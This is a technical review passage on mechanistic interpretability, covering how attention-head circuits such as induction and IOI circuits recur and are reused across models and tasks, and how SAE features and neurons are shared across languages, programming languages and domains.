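Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens of training in models of all sizes. Tigges and colleagues found the same in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most of these models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) identified induction heads in GPT-2 medium by running the model on repeated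 sequences of random tokens, which have no meaning it could rely on. Even Mamba, which has no attention heads, has a similar circuit.

The similar timing in the Pythia models is weaker evidence of universality than the recurrence of induction heads across model families, because the Pythia models all learned from the same data. But any head that behaves in the right way counts as an induction head, whatever else it does, so the recurrence shows only that different families have heads with the same role.

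Successor heads, which Rhys Gould and colleagues described in 2023, respond to an item in a sequence by raising the logit of the next one, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" or "12" after "11". In Pythia, they form at about the same time as induction heads. They help with the Greater-Than task, in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

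The same kind of head can have different effects in different models, so a list of the types of head in a model is not enough to determine how its circuit works. Copy suppression heads, for example, lower the logit of a word the model is about to predict if that word has already appeared. In GPT-2 small, they suppress the correct name in the IOI task and make performance worse. In Pythia, they suppress the wrong name and improve performance, and Merullo and colleagues found a similar head in GPT-2 medium that does the same.

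### A stable algorithm with changing heads

Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training, using up to 154 saved copies of each model. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject. They tested performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters and traced circuits in models of up to 2.8 billion.

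They examined the IOI circuit in the most detail. It has three steps:

1. Induction heads, and in most models duplicate-token heads, detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Inhibition heads pass this information to later heads, steering their attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy "Mary", while copy suppression heads lower the logit of "John".

To test whether this algorithm changes during training, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step. For example, for the second step they ablated the inhibition heads and measured the effect that passed through the name movers. They then divided this by the effect of ablating every earlier head that could influence the name movers. These scores were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the heads in the final step. The scores stayed stable once the circuit formed,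 in all the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head lost its role towards the end of training, just as a head in another layer began to perform it. The model's performance hardly changed, so other heads must have compensated, though Tigges and colleagues did not establish how.

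These results are good evidence that an algorithm can persist while its implementation changes, even within one model. They also help explain why models trained from different seeds might share few individual components but work similarly. The smallest model that learned the task, Pythia-160M, lacked duplicate-token heads, so the algorithm isn't identical at every size. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits.

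However, a score just above 50% means that other mechanisms could be responsible for the rest. The researchers could have missed them because, at each stage of training, they selected heads that fitted the roles already known from GPT-2. All the models also belong to one family, with the same architecture and training data. The tasks are easy, and Tigges and colleagues caution that harder ones may allow more algorithms. Merullo and colleagues' replication in GPT-2 medium partly addresses the concern about a single family, since they found every type of component that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small.

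### Reusing a circuit for another task

Merullo and colleagues mainly asked whether GPT-2 medium uses its IOI circuit for other tasks. They compared it with the circuit for the Colored Objects task, in which a prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

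The two circuits begin and end with much the same heads. The first heads detect a repeated word, which is the subject's name in IOI and the object in Colored Objects, and the mover heads at the end copy the answer. In the middle, the IOI circuit uses inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from the wrong name, while the Colored Objects circuit uses "content gatherer" heads, which collect information about the question and steer the mover heads towards the right color. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colors at random.

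The two circuits shared 25 heads, while four belonged only to the IOI circuit and three only to the Colored Objects circuit, a Jaccard overlap of 25/32, or 78%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about two of the model's 384 heads. The Greater-Than circuit is a more useful comparison. Of its 18 components, three also belonged to the IOI circuit and four to the Colored Objects circuit, so circuits in this model don't always overlap this much.

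Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the missing part of the IOI circuit could work in Colored Objects. The model's three inhibition heads and one copy suppression head were active on this task but didn't help. When they forced all four heads to attend to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. Changing only the copy suppression head raised it to 78.1%, and changing only the inhibition heads to 81.5%.

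The higher accuracy is not very surprising, because the researchers had to know the right answer to direct the heads' attention to the wrong colors. The copy suppression head also lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers was bound to help. The inhibition heads' effect on other heads is more informative. As expected from the IOI circuit, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colors and contributed about three times as much to the correct answer. This shows that the connection between inhibition and mover heads works on a very different kind of prompt, but not that GPT-2 normally uses it well there.

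Even a well-tested case of reuse can't show how common reuse is. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites this result along with a study that found that the model largely reused the IOI circuit, with some extra connections, when the prompt changed. It concludes that researchers shouldn't assume that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting.

### Consistent but unspecific circuits

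High overlap between two tasks' circuits might mean the tasks share an algorithm, or only that both need components every task needs. Li and Subramani tried to separate these possibilities by measuring consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if the same components recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does.

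They studied five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit *S* consists of all the components that appeared in at least half of these sets. Its consistency is

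$$\text{Reuse}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

where *C*ᵢ is the set for example *i* and *n* is the number of examples. If each example's set has 70 components and 60 of them belong to *S*, the reuse is 86%. If the sets were random, almost no component would appear in half of them, so the reuse would be close to zero.

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani set a circuit's activations to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on 200 new examples. The specificity gap for task *A* is

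$$G_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

where Δ is the drop on task *A* after removing the circuit of the task in the superscript. A gap of zero means that removing the circuit for addition, for example, harms addition no more than removing the circuits for other tasks does.

They repeated the experiment with individual MLP neurons as the units.

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
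|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent but barely specific, while neuron circuits were fairly specific but very inconsistent. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of zero. It also held for both attribution methods, even though the two methods found quite different circuits.

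The overlap between circuits largely explains the difference in specificity. With EAP-IG, even circuits for unrelated tasks shared most of their heads and MLP blocks in some models. In Gemma 2, the circuits for true-or-false logic and IOI were identical. Neuron circuits overlapped by at most 0.19, except those for the two sets of science questions, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56.

However, MLP blocks make this low specificity almost unavoidable. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, so a set with 10% of its components contains about 24. In the EAP-IG experiments, nearly all of these were MLP blocks. Two sets of 24 blocks from the same 26 must share at least 22, which gives an overlap of at least 0.85. In all five models, the typical set for addition contained at least 90% of the MLP blocks. Removing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks would probably ruin its performance on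 any task, whichever task the circuit came from.

RelP selected fewer MLP blocks, but its circuits weren't very specific. Removing one reduced accuracy more than removing a random set with the same number and types of components, though the difference was only 11% of the original accuracy. For EAP-IG circuits, the difference was 56%.

These experiments are therefore strong evidence that whole MLP blocks are too large to be useful units for distinguishing tasks. They provide less evidence about attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, each circuit contained about 30 to 45 heads, but only three of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were heads. One placed most of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, as many GPT-2 heads do when they are switched off. Another attended mainly to the prompt, often to the digits, names or truth values the task required.

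Li and Subramani also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. This usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the task the components came from. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%. Heads were more common among the removed components than among the shared ones, so this is some evidence that heads aren't very specific either. But for three of the six tasks, the removal had little effect on the task itself, so many of the removed components may be false positives from the attribution method.

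### Whether SAE features do better

Li and Subramani tested whether SAE features combine the advantages of both kinds of unit, but only in Gemma-2-2B, using published SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer. The specificity gaps below are percentages of each task's original accuracy.

| Units in Gemma-2-2B | Average reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Over 90% | −0.2% |
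| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

SAE features were as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Most of the difference in consistency came from addition, where reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. SAEs with four times as many features gave similar results on the three tasks tested. The feature circuits were smaller, however, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

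The circuits were also only partly specific to their tasks. On addition and the three multiple-choice tasks, removing another task's neurons or features still reduced accuracy by 26% to 31% of its original value. Editing one of these circuits could therefore have considerable side effects.

A circuit can have low consistency and still be well defined. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left the model's accuracy at 100%, but removing the highest-scoring features for each example reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani infer that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. This makes sense because a model that represents "Mary" and "Frodo" with different features has to use different features to predict them. Two examples could therefore follow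 the same algorithm with little overlap in their features.

Consistency also changes during training. In OLMo-2-1B, Li and Subramani counted only heads and MLP blocks that appeared in at least 95% of a task's examples. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67%, and then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion. The decline is compatible with the stable IOI algorithm in Pythia, because the two studies measured different things, but it is another reason not to identify an algorithm with a fixed list of components.

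### What overlap implies about reuse

If unrelated tasks share most of their components, and removing those components harms performance on all the tasks, then high overlap alone is poor evidence that two tasks share an algorithm. The shared components may instead do general work that every task depends on, such as processing the input tokens. Li and Subramani list the study by Merullo and colleagues among those that don't distinguish between these two explanations.

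That criticism is partly right. Merullo and colleagues didn't remove the shared heads and check whether performance on unrelated tasks fell as much as on IOI and Colored Objects. But they patched only attention heads in these two tasks, so MLP blocks can't account for the 78% overlap. Their claim of reuse rests mostly on the much lower overlap they found with Greater-Than and on an intervention they used to check how the heads affect one another.

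Low specificity is compatible with generality across domains. Li and Subramani point out that models may learn operations that support many tasks, and that this may help them generalise. But to show that a component is general in an interesting sense, researchers need to identify an operation it performs in several tasks. An MLP block, for example, could belong to every circuit just because different neurons in it matter for different tasks.

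### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons with SAEs put neurons at a disadvantage by using the outputs of MLP blocks, which already mix the neurons' contributions. In Llama 3.1 8B, they instead used the activations before this mixing, where individual neurons have a special status. The resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller for the same performance.

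The main test was subject-verb agreement, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". Switching the attribution method to RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features. About 200 of the model's several hundred thousand neurons were enough to reproduce its behaviour almost completely, and removing them almost eliminated it. This seriously challenges the idea that neurons are the wrong unit for studying circuits, at least on simple sentences with a fixed template.

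The result seems to conflict with the low consistency of neuron circuits, but the two studies selected neurons differently. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of neurons for each example, about 24,000 in Gemma-2-2B, many of which may contribute very little. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their average score over 300 sentence pairs and kept far fewer. A small set of neurons can matter for a whole task even if most of the active neurons differ between examples. This difference in selection is probably only part of the explanation, because Li and Subramani found that neurons were much less consistent than heads and MLP blocks at every circuit size they tried.

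Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 neurons with high scores, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". Jack Lindsey and colleagues had found the same groups in a different model using learned features. For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activations altered the model's top prediction as expected. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state. In most of the 50 questions they tried, changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

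This resemblance suggests that the two models go through similar steps, but it is weak evidence of universality. Arora and colleagues chose the neurons by hand and already knew the categories from the earlier study. They didn't match these neurons to neurons in another model, so their results don't show whether individual neurons recur across models. Li and Subramani didn't match components between models either, although they found the same trade-off between consistency and specificity in several model families.

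To test directly whether the neurons in circuits recur across models, researchers could trace the circuit for the same task in two models that differ only by random seed, then calculate universality scores for the neurons in each circuit. If these neurons scored much higher than the rest, the small share of universal neurons in GPT-2 would understate how much of the models' useful computation is the same.

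## Features shared between languages

Comparing translations is a cleaner test of a feature's generality than comparing two tasks. Two tasks may require different computations, so it is hard to know how much overlap to expect. A sentence and its translation share a meaning but often hardly any tokens. A feature that is active on both, and not on unrelated sentences, is therefore probably responding to the meaning.

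Serbian allows an even tighter test, because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne (2026) used it to compare the SAE features that are active on the same content in different scripts, languages and wordings. The Jaccard overlap averaged 0.39, against 0.13 for a random baseline. For two sets of equal size, those values correspond to sharing 56% and 23% of their features. Much of the activity follows the content, but a good deal still depends on the script, language or wording.

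### "The opposite of small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produces the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to reproduce what the MLP layers compute. They then drew an attribution graph for each prompt, showing how the features affect one another and the answer.

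The three graphs are very similar. In each, features for small size and for antonyms lead to features for largeness. Other features detect the language of the text, for example from an opening quotation mark in French, and select the word for "large" in that language. The features for size and antonyms are mostly the same in all three languages, while those that detect the language or produce a particular word are specific to one language.

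Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. These counts cover features already labelled multilingual, so they don't estimate how much of the whole model is shared.

To test the graphs, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features in the real model and activated another in its place.

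| Features suppressed | Features activated instead | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Small size | Heat, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the prompt | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

The first two swaps are the best evidence of sharing, because features from an English prompt changed the French and Chinese answers without turning them into English. However, the synonym features had to be six times as active as on their own prompt. The answer changed at about four times their activity on that prompt in every language, which suggests a common mechanism, but activations this strong are weaker evidence of how the model uses these features on ordinary text.

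The antonym features turn "small" into "large" partly by changing where attention heads attend. The graphs also leave out this important step, because the method doesn't explain attention. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as successes rather than a representative sample.

### How sharing varies with depth, size and training

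Lindsey and colleagues also ran a broader test on paragraphs covering many topics, which Claude translated into French and Chinese. In each layer, they calculated the Jaccard overlap between the features active anywhere in a paragraph and those active anywhere in its translation. As a baseline, they did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific, while those in the middle layers were shared much more often.

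Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model. The difference was especially large for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs, which don't share a script. This suggests that larger models rely less on similar spelling, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Each model needs its own transcoder, so some of the difference could come from the transcoders.

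Models also use shared features to represent grammar. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B and looked for features that represent number, gender and tense. When they removed only the multilingual features, the accuracy of classifiers for these properties fell nearly to chance across languages. If each language had its own complete set of grammatical features, removing the shared ones would have reduced accuracy much less.

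Models don't seem to start out with such features. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed BLOOM, a multilingual model, through training on a task in English and French. Early on, BLOOM often had separate features for each language, and most of the shared ones detected punctuation and other delimiters. Many of the separate features later merged, and by the end BLOOM had shared features for more complex patterns, such as an adjective followed by a preposition.

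### Features for a single language

A model that shares features between languages may also have features specific to one language, since it needs some way to avoid answering a French question in Chinese. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched for such features in Llama 3.2 1B, using texts in 15 languages and SAEs with about two million features across all layers.

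For each feature, they calculated *p*ₖ, the share of tokens in language *k* on which it is active. They divided these shares by their total so that they add up to 1, then calculated the entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{15}q_k\ln q_k,\qquad q_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_{l=1}^{15}p_l}$$

A feature active in only one language has an entropy of 0, and one equally active in all 15 has an entropy of ln 15, or 2.71. Suppose a feature is active on 40% of German tokens, 5% of French tokens, 5% of Spanish tokens and none in the other languages. The values of *q* are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.64.

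Entropy ignores how often a feature is active overall, so a feature that activated only once, on a German token, would also score 0. Andrylie and colleagues therefore kept only features that were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in some language. They counted a feature as specific to that language if its rate in every other language was less than half as high. The German feature in the earlier example would pass.

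By these rules, 540 features were language-specific, meaning much more common in one language but not exclusive to it. For example, one Turkish feature also detects verb endings in Romance languages, and a Japanese one is strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words. The number of features that serve one language is probably far higher than 540, because a feature for a single French word would never be active on 10% of tokens.

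Andrylie and colleagues then subtracted the features for one language from the model's activations, at every token and in many layers at once. Prediction error rose mainly in that language. Adding the features often made the model write in that language, although stronger interventions produced more incoherent text. Changing the features for English, however, had little effect on prediction error. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Deng, Wan and colleagues also used such features to control a model's output language.

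These results fit the late part of the pattern in Claude, because most of the 540 features lie in the middle and late layers. The results for early layers seem to conflict, since Andrylie and colleagues found that features shared by 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers, whereas the earliest features in Claude were highly language-specific. The 10% cut-off may explain the difference. Early layers probably have many features for particular words or parts of words, which are language-specific but too rare to pass the cut-off. Common early features, such as those for punctuation, would pass and be shared.

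### Whether the shared features lean towards English

In the usual account, a multilingual model works in three stages. Early layers process the words of the input language, middle layers work with mostly shared features, and late layers turn the result into words of the output language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) supports the last two stages. The study trained several models on different mixtures of languages and found nearly identical representations across languages, followed by language-specific decoding in later layers.

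The main objection is that the middle stage may really be in English, with translation at either end. Claude's shared features are somewhat biased towards English. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for largeness often have stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to words in other languages. Those words depend more on language-specific output features. They conclude that the shared features are multilingual but that English is the default output.

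In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tried to find out when each decision takes effect. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction (such as Hindi to English) but badly in another (such as Kashmiri to Chinese). They then copied the activations at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. For comparison, they also copied in activations from a successful translation of a different sentence. If both sets of activations have the same effect, they carry no information about the particular sentence.

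In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying activations from the successful prompt had little effect before layer 15. At layer 16, most outputs switched to English when that prompt had asked for English. Their similarity to the correct English translation rose by 28.5 points on a 100-point scale, whether or not the activations came from the same sentence. At layer 17, activations from the same sentence began to raise similarity more than those from a different sentence, by 36.1 points compared with 31.8. The model therefore seems to carry an instruction to write English one layer before it carries the content.

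Two other models showed the same order.

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice between closely related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The last column is the least certain. In Gemma, copying changed the language of only 12% of outputs for Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, and 8% for Ukrainian and Russian, so the layer numbers come from few cases. All the results also concern a single token position, and the model may have represented the content earlier at other tokens.

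Qian and Scherrer interpret the early switch as a default towards English. But the successful prompts explicitly asked for English, so the switch alone shows that the activations at layer 16 can make the model write English, not that it would do so unasked. The comparison with other languages is better evidence of a default. Between 68% and 94% of outputs switched when the successful prompt asked for English, compared with only about 44% for Khmer and Chinese, where the switch also came later. However, Qian and Scherrer selected translations that the model did badly, often into languages it handles poorly, and it may switch to English more easily in those cases than in an ordinary French or Chinese answer.

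Qian and Scherrer also tried to reproduce the switch to English with three to seven SAE features per layer, but failed. Andrylie and colleagues succeeded with a very different intervention, changing many features in many layers at every token, whereas Qian and Scherrer changed one layer at one token. An output language may depend on a signal that few individual features capture well, or on one that the model reads from several positions.

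According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a shared middle stage also appears in models trained on balanced data or without any English, for example on French, German, Arabic and Chinese. This shows that English isn't necessary, but changing the training data can't show that the architecture is the cause, so the review goes too far in concluding that shared processing is a fundamental property of the architecture. The lean towards English is a separate matter, and probably reflects how much English most models see in training.

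### Python, Rust and two code models

Studies of a single model can't show whether a pattern comes from the languages or from that model. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared Python and Rust in two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. Programming languages suit this comparison because their grammars define a complete list of constructs, such as loops and imports. Wilam tested 58 constructs in Python and 57 in Rust.

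For each construct, Wilam wrote prompts that all contain it but differ in other ways, and recorded which units in the MLP outputs were active on all of them. Other prompts used the same keyword without its usual role, such as "for" in a comment. Let *A* be the set of units active for the construct and *B* the set active for the bare keyword. The concept fraction is

$$\frac{|A\setminus B|}{|A|}$$

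or the share of units in *A* that are not also in *B*. If 200 units are active for loops and 180 of them are also active for "for" in comments, the concept fraction is 10%.

| What the result depends on | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Rank correlation of concept fractions between the two models | 0.64 for Python, 0.67 for Rust |
| The programming language | Average concept fraction in Rust relative to Python | 2.9 times in Qwen, 2.1 times in DeepSeek |
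| The model | Layers with the highest concept fractions | About 17–19 of 28 in Qwen, 6–7 of 32 in DeepSeek |

Each model also used some of the same units for equivalent constructs in Python and Rust. Across seven pairs of constructs, an average of 39% of units were shared in DeepSeek and 20% in Qwen. The pairs ranked similarly in both models, with loops over a collection sharing the most units and function definitions the fewest.

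Wilam concludes that universality applies to what models represent, not to how they organise the computation. However, the agreement between the two models supports only a weak form of universality, because it shows that the same constructs tend to have distinctive units in both models, not that the units themselves correspond. Some of the agreement may come from the code, since keywords differ in how often they have other uses, and Wilam found that this ambiguity helps predict the concept fraction.

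The differences between the models are also uncertain. Wilam counted a unit as active if its output exceeded 0.5 in absolute value, in both models and at every layer. If activations grow at different rates through the two networks, using the same cut-off could by itself shift the layers where distinctive units appear. In Qwen's late layers, nearly all units passed the cut-off. The large gap in depth between the two models' distinctive units is also surprising, because matched neurons in GPT-2 and matched SAE features in Pythia and Mamba tended to lie at similar relative depths. Wilam didn't correct the overlap between Python and Rust for chance, so DeepSeek's higher figure may partly reflect larger sets of active units.

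Wilam tested the causal role of these units only for Python in Qwen. Setting them to zero had a clear, construct-specific effect for imports, assertions, "try" blocks and "while" loops. The effect was marginal for function definitions and "for" loops. For "break", it was smaller than the effect of removing random units.

### One multilingual model or several monolingual ones

A multilingual model has reasons to share features between languages, since it has a limited number of neurons for all of them, the languages have some tokens in common, and the training data may contain translations. These reasons don't apply to models trained separately on one language each. If those models still develop matching features or circuits, the cause is more likely to lie in the languages themselves or in the world they describe.

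In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) recorded how often each attention head in the multilingual model BLOOM-560M contributed strongly to indirect object identification (IOI) in English and Chinese, and to an English past-tense task. The frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between English and Chinese IOI, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and the past-tense task. Changing the task therefore made more difference than changing the language.

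They then compared GPT-2 small, trained on English, with a distilled version of CPM, a Chinese model of the same architecture. The two models had largely the same circuit. The main exception was the copy suppression heads, which in CPM act on the repeated name, as they do in Pythia. GPT-2 ranked the correct name first in 97.5% of cases, compared with 57.5% for CPM. The result supports the idea that the two models share an algorithm, though the researchers looked for roles they already knew.

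A model needs different circuits for two languages where their grammars differ. English marks the past tense, as in "walked", while a Chinese verb keeps the same form. In Qwen2-0.5B, Zhang and colleagues found a head that copies the verb in both languages and another that promotes past-tense forms and is frequently active only in English. MLP layers also helped mark the tense in English.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, made a much broader comparison of monolingual models. Most of their experiments used Goldfish, a family of small models that each learned one language from its own texts. They ran translated sentences through models for nine languages and measured CKA for all 36 pairs. In the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for shuffled sentences. It was higher for languages with similar grammar, at 0.82 for English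 and German compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Five larger models from different research groups gave 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled sentences, so the similarity isn't limited to Goldfish.

A rotation fitted to about 4,000 translated sentences mapped one model's activations onto another's. For a new sentence, the nearest activations in the other model belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

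Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a model could use the rotated activations. They ran the English model on a prompt about the capital of one country and took its activations at the country's name. They rotated these activations and inserted them into the German model at the name of a different country in a German prompt. The probability of the first country's capital rose in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for activations from the German model itself and about 50% for random activations. The rotation also did better than chance for French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese.

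Zhou and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as flipping the German model's prediction. Their measure counts any rise in the probability of the new capital, however small, so the model's first choice may often have stayed the same. The result is still impressive because a rotation derived from whole sentences transferred facts at a single word. It shows that the two models hold related information in a similar arrangement, though not necessarily as the same features.

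In *Linguistic Universals*, Zhou and Salhan (2025) propose a test of whether individual features are shared between languages. They plan to train a separate SAE on each layer of the Goldfish models, run translated sentences through them, and find the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest average correlation. A group of matched features would count as universal if it covered at least 50%, 75% or 90% of the languages, depending on the cut-off. They expect to find features for punctuation and numerals in every model. No results seem to have appeared by October 2026, and their later study with other colleagues compares whole activation spaces rather than individual features.

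The proposal's baselines also need work. One shuffles the order of the features before matching them, but the best pairing has the same average correlation in any order, so this baseline would equal the real score. Another matches a model's features to a shuffled copy of themselves, which would always give a perfect score. Shuffling the sentences is a useful baseline. The most important control to add would be a second SAE for each model, trained from another seed.

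## Features shared between subjects and tasks

Researchers can compare languages by using translations of the same text, but a paragraph about contract law has no counterpart in chemistry. It is also unknown in advance how much computation addition and recognising an emotion should share. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as sharing before they measure it, and different decisions can lead to very different results.

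### Three ways to score generality

One score is the overlap between sets of important neurons. Researchers rank a model's neurons by importance for each domain, keep the top share *p*, and calculate the Jaccard overlap of the resulting sets. If the sets were random, the overlap of *m* of them would be about

$$J_m=\frac{p^m}{1-(1-p)^m}$$

| Share of neurons kept | Two random sets | Three random sets |
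|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.0000003 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 5% | 0.026 | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.004 |

Real sets of neurons nearly always overlap more than they would by chance, because some neurons rank high on any text. This overlap therefore shows that the same neurons matter in several domains, but not that they represent the same thing in each.

Another score measures how widely a feature's activation is spread over domains. It uses the same entropy *H* as the search for language-specific features, with domains in place of languages. The effective number of domains is *e* to the power *H*. A feature that is active on 2% of legal tokens, 2% of medical tokens and nothing else has an effective number of 2. The neuron for medical text in GPT-2 would score close to 1. However, rare features can look specialised by chance. If a feature activates five times at random in a collection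 with four equally large domains, the probability that all five activations fall in the same domain is 1 in 256. Among 10,000 such features, about 39 would appear to be specific to one domain.

The third score, transfer, measures how accurately a detector trained to find a property in one dataset finds it in another. If half the examples have the property, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Transfer is the most demanding of the three scores because the detector has to respond to the right examples in the new domain. A neuron, by contrast, can be important in two domains for unrelated reasons. But a detector can fail to transfer even if the model has a general feature, because the detector may have learned a shortcut that works only on its training data.

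### Mathematics, code and general text

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, measured the overlap between neurons that matter for mathematics problems (MATH-500), Python programming tasks (MBPP+) and general text (WikiText-2). Their method starts from the fact that an MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions. At each token, it calculates how far neuron *j* pushes in the direction of the total:

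$$e_j=a_j\,\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\frac{\Delta\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\Delta\mathbf{r}\rVert}$$

Here *a*ⱼ is the neuron's activation, **w**ⱼ is its list of output weights and Δ**r** is the layer's whole output. The values of *e*ⱼ add up to the length of Δ**r**. If the output has length 10 and one neuron's *e* is 2, that neuron accounts for a fifth of the length. The method averages *e*ⱼ over many tokens, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and keeps the highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

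With this much text, the score mostly measures a neuron's average contribution, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a measure of consistency. Suppose one neuron contributes 1 at every token, and another contributes 100 at one token in a hundred and nothing elsewhere. Both average 1, and over the 98,560 tokens that one model generated for the programming tasks, the penalty would lower the second neuron's score by only about 5%. A neuron that contributes a lot on only a few tokens can therefore rank near the top.

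The study applies the same calculation to what it calls attention neurons, which are the individual entries in the combined output of a layer's attention heads. These are the overlaps between all three domains, averaged over layers:

| Share kept in each layer | Attention neurons | MLP neurons | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.264 | 0.085 | 0.00003 |
| 5% | 0.249 | 0.110 | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 0.258 | 0.137 | 0.004 |

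The overlap of 0.264 for attention neurons is the number selected for all three domains divided by the number selected for any of them. The shared neurons must make up a larger fraction of each domain's own set, between 35% and 52%, depending on how many other neurons belong to exactly two sets. For MLP neurons, the range is 12% to 22%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that attention neurons are more general than MLP neurons. The gap is large, but the two kinds of unit aren't equivalent, because the axes of an attention head's output, unlike those of an MLP layer, don't form a privileged basis. If each entry of a head's output mixes many features, it may rank high in all three domains because different features are active in each. Counting whole heads, or features learned from their outputs, would be fairer.

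To test whether the selected neurons matter, Wang and colleagues excluded any that also ranked high on general text, then set the top 1% of the remaining code neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B to zero. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Unmodified | Without code MLP neurons | Without code attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (code, used to select the neurons) | 82.3 | 3.2 | 65.9 |
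| HumanEval+ (code) | 83.5 | 1.2 | 80.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.4 | 85.4 | 90.3 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 87.3 | 75.1 | 68.7 |
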